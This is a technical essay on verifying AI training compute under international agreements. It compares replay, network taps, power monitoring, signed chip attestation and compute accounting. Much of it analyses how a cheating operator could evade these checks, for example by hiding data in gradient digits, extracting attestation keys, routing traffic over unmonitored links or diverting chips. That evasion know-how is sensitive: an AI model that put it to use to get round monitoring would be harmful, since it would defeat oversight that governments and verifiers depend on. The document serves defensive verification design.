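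A modified random-direction test might also be useful, because a verifier that replays a fragment of a large ring may have to repeat the work of hundreds of workers. The operator would commit to each worker's gradient and to the total, and the verifier would then announce a random direction. The operator would report one number per worker, and these should add up to the corresponding number for the total. Because the operator could make up numbers that add up correctly, the verifier would recompute the gradients of a few randomly chosen workers and check their reported numbers. The facility wouldn't need to receive all the gradients, but a small sample could still miss a single false one, and the comparison would have to allow for rounding.

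A verifier could also run Gauntlet's loss comparison on its own computers. The result would be evidence that somebody had trained on the assigned data but, like replay, couldn't show how many machines took part. It also couldn't rule out the use of other data.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the case of a single untrusted trainer. Its method is unrelated to Psyche's witnesses. A program on the trainer's machines records hashes of the data, the optimiser state and a fingerprint of the weights at every step, and replays randomly chosen steps. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared update between them.

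To make the fingerprint quickly, the program multiplies each block of weights by a fixed random matrix, which reduces every row to a few numbers, and hashes the result. If it keeps ten numbers per row, a change to ten or fewer weights in a row will almost certainly alter the fingerprint. To keep the fingerprint the same, an attacker would have to change more than ten weights in a row so that the effects cancel out, and a replay of that step should then reveal the change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

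The scheme doesn't need any honest peers, but it needs one component that the trainer can't control. In theory, this could be a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly. To save time, the practical version uses a deliberately obscured program, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which they built the scheme for, but it is much riskier when a government owns the machines and has months to reverse-engineer the program.

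## Chips and network cards that sign their own records

Liu and Sharma's recording program depends on a component that the trainer can't copy or alter, which could be a chip with a secret signing key. If trusted software on each chip logged every gradient exchange and the chip signed the log, the verifier would have a record from the machines that did the work. Signatures from four different chips would also be evidence that four chips took part, which replay can't show.

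### What attestation confirms

Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and its hardware blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset.

Attestation lets an outsider confirm what a chip has loaded. NVIDIA burns a private key into each chip during manufacture. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. Because the random number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old report.

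Confidential computing adds the sealed environment described earlier, which also stops the machine's owner from changing a program while it runs.

An attestation report normally covers only the start of a job. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* calls the check "typically a one-time startup event", and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a signed measurement of the software "loaded at launch". A chip could therefore pass the check and later join undeclared exchanges without changing the report.

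Baker and colleagues propose to fill this gap with workload certificates, which are signed records of what a chip did. The operator declares whether a job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights and the training data. The system software compares this declaration with the code and the running data. It then signs a certificate, or signs a log that the verifier can check later. The scheme needs secure boot that the operator can't secretly disable, but confidential computing is optional.

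A limited version already exists as open-source software. Checking the declaration is harder when the operator wants to deceive the software, and Baker and colleagues list this problem as unsolved. The software can't assume that data entering a cluster is training data and data leaving it is the model, because an operator could generate the training data inside the cluster or hide the weights in ordinary-looking output. The pattern of data movement is one useful clue, since training involves the model's weights in all-reduces and produces them as its main output.

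### A certificate for one all-reduce

Baker and colleagues leave the exact contents of a certificate open. For the earlier example of four nodes training an 8-billion-parameter model, each worker's certificate for a single step could contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Hash of the training code | It matches the declared code |
| Step | 1,204 | The preceding certificate is for step 1,203 |
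| Group | Identities of the four chips | All four are on the agreed list |
| Bytes | 24 GB sent, 24 GB received | The totals fit a ring all-reduce |
| Own gradient | Hash, different for each worker | A replay of that worker's batch gives the same hash |
| Result | Hash, identical for all workers | All four certificates agree |
| Weights | Hashes from before and after the update | The "before" hash matches the preceding "after" hash |

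These entries cover the traffic, the content and the update. They also close a loophole in the simpler test that compares workers' weights. In that test, an operator could calculate one hash and report it for every worker, but here each chip would have to sign its own.

If each of 1,000 workers produced one 500-byte certificate per step, the certificates would total about 50 GB over 100,000 steps, far less than a tap records in a day. Hashing the gradients would take more effort, and replay would still have to reproduce each worker's rounding exactly.

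The certificates would cover only the exchanges that the system software monitored. If a program could send data through an unmonitored network port, the certificates could all be accurate and still omit an exchange.

### Missing certificates

To support a claim that no other exchange took place, the verifier has to know that the operator hasn't deleted any certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check, which a verifier could combine:

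- **Counters.** Each chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. If the count is 5,000 and the operator hands over 4,990, ten are missing.
- **Accounting for time.** Each certificate states how much computing time the job used. If 32 chips ran for a day, their certificates should add up to 768 chip-hours.
- **Licences.** Chips send their certificates to the verifier at intervals and lose some of their functions if they don't receive a confirmation in time.

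A counter is useless if the operator can restart the chip with other software, and hardware often lets its owner turn off secure boot. A firmware update could remove that option, although hardware vendors' earlier attempts at this had exploitable flaws. A chip could also count every clock cycle it runs without approved firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest random challenges that only the approved firmware could answer quickly, and power meters to show whether a chip ran when it was supposedly off.

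### Honest chips wired to silent ones

An operator could also build a cluster in which only some chips keep certificates. The others could exchange gradients with each other, or with the certificate-keeping chips, and leave no record of their own. A main processor could likewise be set up to send instructions to a certificate-keeping AI chip without logging them.

Baker and colleagues' answer is for chips to check one another before they communicate. In outline, the check could work like this when a new machine tries to join node 1:

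1. Node 1 sends the new machine a random number.
2. The new machine's chip creates a temporary encryption key. It signs the number, a hash of its system software and the public part of the key.
3. Node 1 checks that the signature belongs to a chip on the verifier's list and that the software is an approved version.
4. The two chips encrypt all further traffic using that key, and each enters the other's identity in its certificates.

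A chip that keeps no records would fail at the third step. It could try a relay attack, forwarding the random number to an honest chip elsewhere and passing back the reply. But the honest chip would hold the private part of the temporary key, so the relaying chip couldn't read the traffic. In a ring all-reduce, each worker exchanges data with only two neighbours, so if every worker checks both, a chip that keeps no records can't join the ring.

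The check has to cover much more than the AI chips. In a talk abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, describe how hard it is to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. They list relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve together. Encryption between the chips would also hide the exchange from a network tap, unless the chips released the keys afterwards.

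Peer checks cannot detect a cluster made entirely of unrecorded chips. To find one, the verifier needs an inventory of the operator's chips, or chips that stop working properly without a licence.

### What current hardware offers

NVIDIA's products already have several of the necessary parts, but the company designed these parts to protect customers' data from the data centre's owner, not to report on what either party does.

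On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a customer can place eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one protected environment. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. Hopper encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, but not NVLink traffic between GPUs. The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic as well, again for up to eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for its confidential containers, every GPU on a machine has to be in confidential mode. This rule prevents mixing modes within a node, but doesn't prevent some nodes from running in confidential mode while others don't.

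Each encrypted message carries a tag that depends on its contents and on a counter that the sender and receiver both keep. If someone changes a message in transit or resends an old one, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. A record of these tags could help prove what two chips exchanged, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the tags only as protection against tampering. Full confidential mode also disables the chip's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A verifier who requires this mode therefore can't use the performance counters.

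Support for communication between nodes is less developed. NVIDIA's (2025) operations guide for its confidential modes lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported. This feature lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card, and large training clusters commonly use it to exchange gradients. Without it, the data has to take a slower route through the main processor's memory.

VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a rack. Nertney and Gilson also mention an NVIDIA solution for confidential computing across several nodes. This wider coverage would bring far more of a training run under one attestation scheme, although large runs also need links between racks.

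Network cards would be a good place to record those links. NVIDIA issues certificates that can be used to verify the identity of its network cards, and ordinary cards already count bytes. Byte counts signed by the card would be much harder to fake than the output of the monitoring program in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, which ran on the operator's own machines. The card would need firmware written to sign them, because identity certificates don't record traffic. Hashing the traffic is more demanding. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the network speed between racks as 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, four times the rate at which Cankaya estimates a mid-range programmable chip can hash.

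Encryption can slow gradient exchange severely. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured data-parallel training on four GPUs in confidential mode. Each step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Every message that left a chip's package had to be encrypted at one end and decrypted at the other. In a ring of N GPUs, this happens in each of the 2(N−1) rounds, so six times per exchange with four GPUs and 14 times with eight. Overlapping the exchange with computation, which usually hides much of the delay, helped very little.

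NVIDIA's own figures for inference on Blackwell Ultra chips are much better, with throughput falling by 1.0% to 7.5%. The model had 397 billion parameters and would have needed more than one chip, so the test probably included exchanges over encrypted NVLink. This suggests that dedicated encryption hardware removes most of the slowdown inside a node, but it doesn't show how much training across several nodes would slow down. A verifier could avoid the slowdown by using workload certificates without confidential computing, since the certificates need signatures but not secrecy.

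### Attacks on the signing key

A certificate proves nothing if the operator can obtain the key that signs it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. The keys let them run GPU workloads outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's confidential computing checks.

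Intel (2025) replied that its technology is still not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. It had said the same after Wiretap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on older memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur set a similar limit for NVIDIA, aiming to stop "basic physical attacks", including devices on the memory connection that leak data, but excluding "sophisticated physical attacks".

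That exclusion may be reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and dishonest staff. It is a serious weakness for verification, because the operator owns the machines and can open them in private. An operator who extracted the keys from four machines could train on one node and sign certificates for four, or certify exchanges that never happened. Cameras and random inspections would make extracting the keys riskier, but the operator might do it before the inspectors arrive.

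Software attacks could also undermine workload certificates, which depend on system software that the operator's programs can't override. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how an attacker can flip bits in a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, and use the resulting errors to take control of the GPU and then the main processor. That kind of control could let the operator's programs override the system software. The researchers demonstrated the full sequence on only one GPU, and they did not attack confidential computing.

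Baker and colleagues call the record of such security features mixed at best. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies in 2024. Vendors can fix some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the silicon usually last as long as the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A separate guarantee processor

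Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the record-keeping to a second chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", which monitors the AI chip and signs claims about its work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

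Guarantee processors would authenticate one another, so they could jointly sign claims about a training run spread over many chips. For a gradient exchange, each could record what its AI chip sent and received. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, also covers forming encrypted clusters and the option of repurposing the network card.

An AI chip has to be fast, and its designers often have to choose between speed and security. A separate guarantee processor can be much simpler, which makes it easier to examine. The enclosure also makes an attack like *TEE.fail* harder, because the memory is inside it.

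FlexHEGs are still mostly a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls them conceptual and recommends developing simpler measures, such as licences and fixed sets of chips, in the meantime. Funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues, who think some versions could be added to existing chips but expect the strongest to need new hardware around the chip. Nobody has yet shown that an enclosure can resist tampering by a government that has years to practise on spare copies.

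### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Baker and colleagues argue that checks built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they consider. Power meters and network taps monitor a chip from outside, so the verifier has to infer what the chip was doing. System software can examine the code and data directly.

That advantage depends on trusting whoever made the chip. Even research systems designed to resist a dishonest operator usually trust the manufacturer. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large AI models, assumes that an attacker controls the host machine but that Intel's processor and NVIDIA's H100 work as specified. Under an agreement between the United States and China, a Chinese verifier would have good reason to doubt that the chips work as specified, because the American government might have influenced their design. NVIDIA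 also normally decides which firmware its chips accept, so it could approve a version that signs false certificates.

Baker and colleagues think these problems may be solvable over a longer period. The verifier could replace the keys that approve firmware. Chip designers could disclose the security parts of their designs, and inspectors could take randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer and use an electron microscope to compare them with the disclosed design. If 1% of chips had a hidden change and inspection always revealed it, destroying 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million.

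Cankaya doubts that inspection would always reveal malicious changes to a chip. Researchers have made such changes, called hardware trojans, by altering only the chemical doping of the silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

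Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that closely inspecting selected parts of a chip might detect even analog trojans. But that work concerns trojans that add a small circuit, which inspectors can look for, and a trojan made only by changing the doping adds no circuit. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers give mutually trusted processors much lower priority than the arrangement described earlier, in which each side checks the same data on its own chips.

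The disagreement is partly about timing. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could install within weeks or months, and Baker and colleagues agree that, without a major research effort, on-chip checks will probably remain possible to circumvent. Cankaya's position is stronger for an agreement between rival states in the next few years. Signed records could be useful sooner between a company and a regulator that both trust the chip's manufacturer, particularly if inspectors also guard the machines.

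### A correct plan and an executed one

A genuine certificate confirms that the chips ran a particular program, but that program may synchronise gradients wrongly. This happens by accident quite often. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) studied errors in how three training systems divide work among chips. They found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, and 26 of the 79 involved communication.

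One of their examples uses four GPUs, numbered 0 to 3, where GPUs 2 and 3 each calculate part of the same result and have to add the parts with an all-reduce. Suppose the four GPUs hold the values 1, 2, 3 and 5, in that order. GPUs 2 and 3 should both end up with 3 + 5 = 8. Two mistakes would give them the wrong values without crashing training. If a wrong setting skips the all-reduce, they continue with 3 and 5. If the program includes all four GPUs in the group, they both get 11.

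Such errors can go unnoticed for months. In their conference slides, Lu and colleagues describe a scaling error in Megatron-LM that affected training on several GPUs. It went undiscovered for more than eight months, and many models were trained in that time.

TrainVerify looks for these errors before training starts. It takes the model as its developers would write it for a single machine, f, and the plan for running it on many chips, g. It then tries to prove that

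g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x

To do this, the software replaces the numbers in both versions with algebraic symbols and uses an automated solver to check whether the resulting formulas are always equal. A full-size model has too many numbers for this, so TrainVerify shrinks the lists of numbers while preserving the structure of the calculation. It also divides the model into stages, proves each one separately and links the proofs. Because it uses exact algebra, rounding differences can't cause false alarms as they do in replay.

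Lu and colleagues used TrainVerify to prove the plans correct for Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs and DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048. The proofs took 47 and 31 hours respectively in the first version of the paper, and about eight and nine hours by the time of the conference. TrainVerify also detected all 14 real errors that they recreated, each in less than a minute, and found two new kinds of error in nnScaler.

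TrainVerify's proof covers only the plan. It assumes that the single-machine version is what the developers intended, and it doesn't check the communication library or the low-level programs that carry out the plan. It also doesn't show whether the operator ran that plan. A verifier could combine the proof with workload certificates by requiring each certificate to include a hash of the proven plan. The proof would show that the plan synchronises gradients correctly, and the certificate would show that the chips loaded it. Matching result hashes from all the workers would then be evidence that the exchange worked.

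A proof would also make it harder to pass off cheating as an accident. Without one, an operator whose workers ended a step with different results could plausibly blame an error like those in Megatron-LM. If the agreement required a proof before training began, the operator could no longer blame the plan, though it could still blame the communication library or a faulty chip.

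## What a cheating operator could fake

An operator might claim a gradient exchange that never took place, for instance to make a declared training run seem to occupy chips that are really doing something else. Or it might exchange gradients for a job it never declared. In both cases, it has to leave convincing evidence everywhere the verifier looks, and faking each piece takes resources.

### Claiming an exchange that never happened

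Filler traffic has to match the size and timing of a real all-reduce. Sending it uses network capacity but little computing, so the chips would draw less power than in training. The operator could hide this by running dummy calculations, but would then pay for much of the electricity a training run uses without getting a model. Comparing a captured fragment of the traffic with a replay would expose the filler immediately.

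Recycled gradients are more convincing because they were once genuine. The operator saves a gradient from an earlier step or another job and sends it again. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each saved gradient takes 16 GB of storage. Searching the recorded traffic for repeats would rarely help, because a tap that records 0.01% of the traffic has only about a 0.01% chance of having also recorded the other copy of a given fragment. The verifier has to replay the declared step, which would give a different gradient from the one sent.

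An operator could also exchange the right gradients and then discard the total. This takes as much compute as honest training, so the likely aim would be to end up with a different model from the declared one. Power measurements can't reveal it. Kimpson's detector flagged every window of a training run that discarded its updates, as it did for ordinary training. Replay should reveal it at the next step, because the next gradient depends on the updated weights. To keep passing replay checks, the operator would have to keep an up-to-date copy of the declared model. No source has tested this, but it follows from how training works.

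A single machine can do the calculations that the operator attributes to several, but it would fall behind schedule if the verifier used fresh random numbers to choose the batches, as described earlier. If the verifier has taps, the machine also has to supply the other machines with the partial sums they are supposed to have calculated.

### Hiding an exchange that did happen

Cankaya breaks a hidden job into three tasks: getting instructions to the chips, running the job without leaving detectable traces, and getting the results out. The operator fails if the verifier catches it even once.

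An operator can hide undeclared data in declared traffic wherever numbers can change without failing a check. The last digits of a gradient can carry hidden data if the verifier accepts close matches. So can values the verifier can't recompute, such as chip temperatures and precise timestamps in diagnostic messages. Cankaya suggests fixing the format of these messages and sending fewer of them, and guesses that the data centre's outside links could then leak about 100 bits per second. At that rate, a 4 GB compressed gradient would take ten years to send, though a short research result could still get out. The last digits of gradients can carry far more data, and only exact replay rules this out.

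A cheating operator could hide training by keeping synchronisation inside a copper-linked rack, so that none of its traffic crosses the tapped links. The model and its training state would have to fit in the rack's memory, and the run could use only that rack's chips. If the operator had declared only inference, a power meter might still show that training was taking place. A declared training job in the same rack would give the operator an explanation for that reading.

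Synchronising rarely may reduce the model's quality, as some DiLoCo results suggest, but it gives a sampling recorder fewer exchanges to catch. With the 7.5% chance per exchange from the earlier example, the recorder would have only a 32% chance of catching a job that made five exchanges.

To bypass the monitor, an operator would need hardware such as an extra cable, a radio or a management network that the verifier overlooked. Computers also emit signals unintentionally, but these carry data too slowly for gradients. Cankaya cites laboratory tests in which radio emissions from memory carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres. A 4 GB gradient would take a year to send at that rate, compared with about a minute over a hidden 500 Mb/s radio. The best defences are probably radio sensors and cabling inspections. Several taps along a route can also reveal traffic that takes an unexpected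 path.

### How each method performs

The table assumes that the counters, meters and taps report accurately and that the taps cover only links between nodes. It also assumes that signed records contain hashes of the program, the gradients and the weights, and that the operator hasn't extracted any signing keys. Finally, it assumes that most peers belong to other people, because peer checks would catch nothing if one operator owned all of them. No source has tested every combination, so most of the table's verdicts are inferences from how the methods work.

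| Forgery | Volume | Power | Taps with replay | Replay alone | Peer checks | Signed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler traffic | Missed: size and timing are right | Partly: low power gives it away, unless the chips do dummy work | Caught: the numbers don't match the replay | Missed if the checkpoints come from real training elsewhere | Caught: recomputation gives a different hash | Caught: the program isn't the declared one |
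| Recycled gradients | Missed: the size is right | Partly: low power gives it away, unless the chips do dummy work | Caught: the gradient belongs to another step or job | Partly: shows up only if it changed the weights | Caught: it doesn't match the assigned batch | Caught: resending it takes a different program |
| Real gradients, discarded | Missed: the exchange is real | Missed: the power pattern looks the same | Caught: the next gradient is wrong | Caught: the next checkpoint is wrong | Caught: later gradients are wrong | Caught: the weight hashes show no update |
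| One machine posing as several | Partly: other links are quiet without filler | Partly: other machines are idle without dummy work | Partly: the numbers are right but may be late | Missed: the result is the same | Missed: the work is correct, wherever it ran | Caught: the other chips' signatures are missing |
| Data hidden in declared traffic | Missed: there are no extra bytes | Missed: sending it takes no noticeable extra power | Partly: only exact replay exposes small changes | Missed: no traffic is checked | Partly: only exact hashes expose small changes | Partly: the declared program might hide the data |
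| Exchange inside an unmonitored domain | Missed: nothing crosses the counted links | Partly: training shows unless declared training covers it | Missed: nothing crosses the tapped links | Missed: the job is undeclared | Missed: the job is outside the shared run | Caught if every chip keeps records |
| Rare synchronisation | Partly: low limits stop large models but not all small ones | Partly: each worker may still pulse | Partly: there are few exchanges to record | Missed: the job is undeclared | Missed: the job is outside the shared run | Caught: every exchange leaves a record |
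| Links that bypass the monitor | Missed: the link has no counter | Partly: the training may show, but not the link | Missed: the link has no tap | Missed: the job is undeclared | Missed: the job is outside the shared run | Partly: only if chips log every port |

Signed records do well in the table largely because of the assumption about keys, which researchers have already managed to extract from real machines.

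*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that every verification tool is imperfect and that verifiers often need to combine tools to cover one another's weaknesses. Combining them can also make cheating less worthwhile. An operator passing off one machine's work as the work of four could send filler data to inflate the byte count and run dummy work to raise the power readings. But all four machines would then be running at close to full power, so the operator would save very little.

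### Diverting 100 chips out of 1,000

Suppose an operator declares a 30-day training run on 1,000 chips but secretly uses 100 of them to train another model. No source has tested this case, and the figures depend on these assumptions:

- The cluster has 250 nodes with four chips each, and the operator diverts 25 nodes.
- Each node is one worker. Both models have 8 billion parameters and 16 GB gradients.
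- The declared job runs a ring all-reduce at every step. With all 1,000 chips, a step takes two seconds, and the time grows in proportion if fewer chips do the same work.
- Every chip draws 1,000 W while computing and 700 W while waiting for an exchange.
- The verifier has a byte counter on every node, a power meter for the whole site, and enough data to replay the declared steps.

If an operator diverts 25 nodes from a 250-node ring to a hidden job, the traffic counters on the remaining nodes barely change, with each node sending 31.86 GB per step instead of 31.87 GB. The verifier would notice if the diverted nodes stopped sending, but the operator could keep them in the ring to pass on the other nodes' sums. If the hidden job also synchronised at every step, each diverted node would send another 30.72 GB per step, almost doubling its traffic. If it synchronised every 500 steps and spread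 the data evenly over them, the increase would be only 0.2%, which could be hard to distinguish from resent packets.

The site's total energy use would hardly change, because the diverted chips would work as hard as before. But 900 chips doing the work of 1,000 would take 2.22 seconds per step, so the main cycle in the site's power use would slow from 0.50 to 0.45 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues use five-minute traces that can separate frequencies about 0.003 cycles per second apart, so a meter could measure this change. They also note that overheating and network congestion can cut training speed by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours, but a slowdown that lasted the whole month would be harder to explain.

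**Replay.** If the 900 chips did all the declared work correctly, every replayed step would pass. The only clue would be that the run took 33.3 days instead of 30. The operator could stay on schedule by leaving out 10% of each batch, but replaying any full step would expose the omission. If the verifier replayed only one random worker's share at a time, it would need 44 checks for a 99% chance of finding a missing share.

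The operator could avoid all these discrepancies by declaring a slower run from the start. If it declared 2.22 seconds per step, the traffic, power rhythm, finishing date and replays would all match the declaration. The verifier would then have to ask whether 1,000 chips should have been faster.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work an operator declared with what its machines could have done in the same time. Scher and Thiergart describe the operator as trying to show that too few chip-hours remain unverified to carry out a violation. In the example, the cluster had 720,000 chip-hours available, and the hidden job used 72,000 of them.

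This method can catch forgeries that pass every check on content. Replay can show that the declared work was genuine, but not that it was the only work. A hidden training run uses chip time even if its gradients stay within a rack or travel over a secret cable.

Baker and colleagues outline three ways to do the accounting:

- **Assume efficient work.** The verifier counts the hours that chips were active, perhaps with an electricity meter on each server, and estimates how many hours the declared work should have taken.
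- **Estimate operations from power.** It converts energy use into a number of operations and compares that with the number the declared work required.
- **Match power patterns.** It accounts only for hours in which the power draw, or another physical measurement, looks as it should for a declared job that the verifier has checked.

For the method based on efficient work, the formula is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

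Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a well-run version of the example job reaches 40%. Nine hundred chips at 40% do as much as 1,000 chips at 36%, so a dishonest operator could simply claim that its software was a little inefficient. Whether this works depends on the utilisation that the verifier assumes:

| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip-hours missing, honest run on 1,000 chips | Chip-hours missing, 100 chips diverted |
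|---|---|---|
| 36% | None | None |
| 40% | None | 10% |
| 44% | 9% | 18% |

If the verifier assumes the lowest utilisation, it misses the hidden job entirely, while assuming the highest makes an honest operator appear to be hiding 9% of its capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice and giving honest operators technical help to reach it. But utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. Replay on matching hardware could narrow the estimate by showing how fully the declared job would have used the chips.

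An operator could also overstate how many operations its declared training repeats. During training, chips often recalculate parts of the forward pass because storing the results would take too much memory. If the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four. An operator that claimed to repeat it but stored the results instead would have up to a quarter of the declared operations left for other work. Scher and Thiergart warn that this gap could hide illicit computing. Limits on the links between pods would still work, because a pod without enough bandwidth can't usefully join a larger run, even if its chips have operations to spare.

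An operator could also exaggerate the declared work. Baker and colleagues consider operators that declare the same job twice or pad the declared code with calculations the chips never ran. They think padded code would be the hardest to detect and suggest using a compiler and an AI model to look for calculations that have no effect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists a related open problem, in which an operator brings in the results of extra computation disguised as training data.

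### How much computing an energy reading could hide

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden work a power meter might miss on A100 chips. They define β as the largest hidden computation that the energy reading can't rule out, divided by the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case, β was 1.16. A real schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work hid at least 0.41 of that capacity.

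The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. An operator can therefore run the declared work with less energy and use the saved energy for hidden work. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. An A100's peak rate is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If declared 16-bit work takes half the available time, the chip could do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

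When the verifier could rerun the declared work under known operating conditions and impose other restrictions, β fell to 0.059. If this result carried over to the 1,000-chip cluster, the verifier could rule out 100 diverted chips but not 50.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, any one of which would probably slow training substantially with current algorithms: accounting for more than 95% of computing, wiping memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of them could carry hidden data. The 95% figure is based on the assumption that an operator might keep about 5% of its chips in secret data centres. Those chips could calculate the updates for reinforcement learning while declared inference chips secretly generated the attempts. Once the verifier has accounted for 95% of the declared chips, the remaining 5%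 would add little to what the secret sites could already do.

Accounting for a known data centre doesn't reveal a secret one. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread large training runs over several sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Even so, they think that with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. One option is to install simple verification hardware in data centres and build a shared facility for confidential checks.

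### Memory challenges

A hidden training run also needs memory for its model and optimiser state. The verifier can leave no room for these by filling all the memory with random numbers and testing samples of them. This is another use of the timed memory checks described earlier, which Cankaya calls memory challenges and which can also test whether a node holds its own copy of the weights.

Filling the memory this way could erase a hidden model, but it interrupts normal work. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes and filling its solid-state drives hours. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes. An operator limited to 100 kB/s would need about eight hours to reload a 3 GB hidden model, so it couldn't finish between wipes. At Cankaya's estimated speeds, wipes that frequent would leave no time for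 useful work. Less frequent wipes could still help against larger models, which take longer to reload.

The check also has to be very thorough. A rack of 100 chips with 192 GB of memory each has 19,200 GB in total, so a 1 GB model would fit in 0.005% of it. The post's main text calls memory wipes possibly impractical, but in a later note its author expects researchers to build prototypes of some of the proposed measures, probably including memory checks, within a few months. Cankaya describes Amodo's experiments with memory wipes as early-stage.

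*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timed computing and memory tasks as a way to estimate how heavily an operator is using its chips, even when the verifier trusts neither the chips nor the machines around them. Kimpson and colleagues point out that these tasks run on the operator's own hardware. They are therefore more useful as a supplement to outside meters and taps than as a replacement.

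### Telling a fault from a fraud

When a check fails, the verifier has to judge whether the cause was a malfunction or a violation, because excusing every failure would deter nobody and treating them all as violations could destroy the agreement with false accusations. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem, and cites the mistaken claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq to show the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

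Counting failures can help if both sides have measured the normal error rate. In the earlier example, one honest record in 1,000 failed for technical reasons, or about three in 3,000 checks. If such failures are independent, the verifier would see ten or more only about 0.1% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence that something was wrong. But an operator who falsified another record in every 1,000 would average six failures and reach ten only about 8% of the time. With 30,000 checks and an equally strict threshold, the verifier would detect that operator more than 90% of the time.

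The type of failure matters too. A single flipped bit in a stored recording changes one number, whereas using the wrong batch changes almost every number in the gradient. The number of differences isn't conclusive, because an error early in a calculation can also change many later numbers. Exact replay, which Cankaya demonstrated for inference, prevents an operator from blaming mismatches on rounding.

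Missing data is easier to judge, because an operator who can't produce it fails the challenge. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing the outside traffic of a data centre with 100,000 chips would take up to 1,260 PB of disk space. That would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, so an operator could hardly claim that keeping the records was too expensive.

An alarm from a power monitor is weaker evidence, because it means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but not automatically to a finding of guilt.

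The verifier's own monitor can also fail without raising an alarm. Kimpson recommends testing it with known training runs. One such test exposed a faulty version that flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The version described earlier, whose reference recording included some training, still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, but it missed every window of one run in which training and inference shared the chip. The test runs therefore have to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about.

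Interviews could help when technical evidence is unclear, because a fraud, unlike a fault, requires people to plan it. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between the verifier and the operator's staff, where employees could check the declarations against what they know. These meetings would be less useful if the operator told only a few loyal people about the hidden job.
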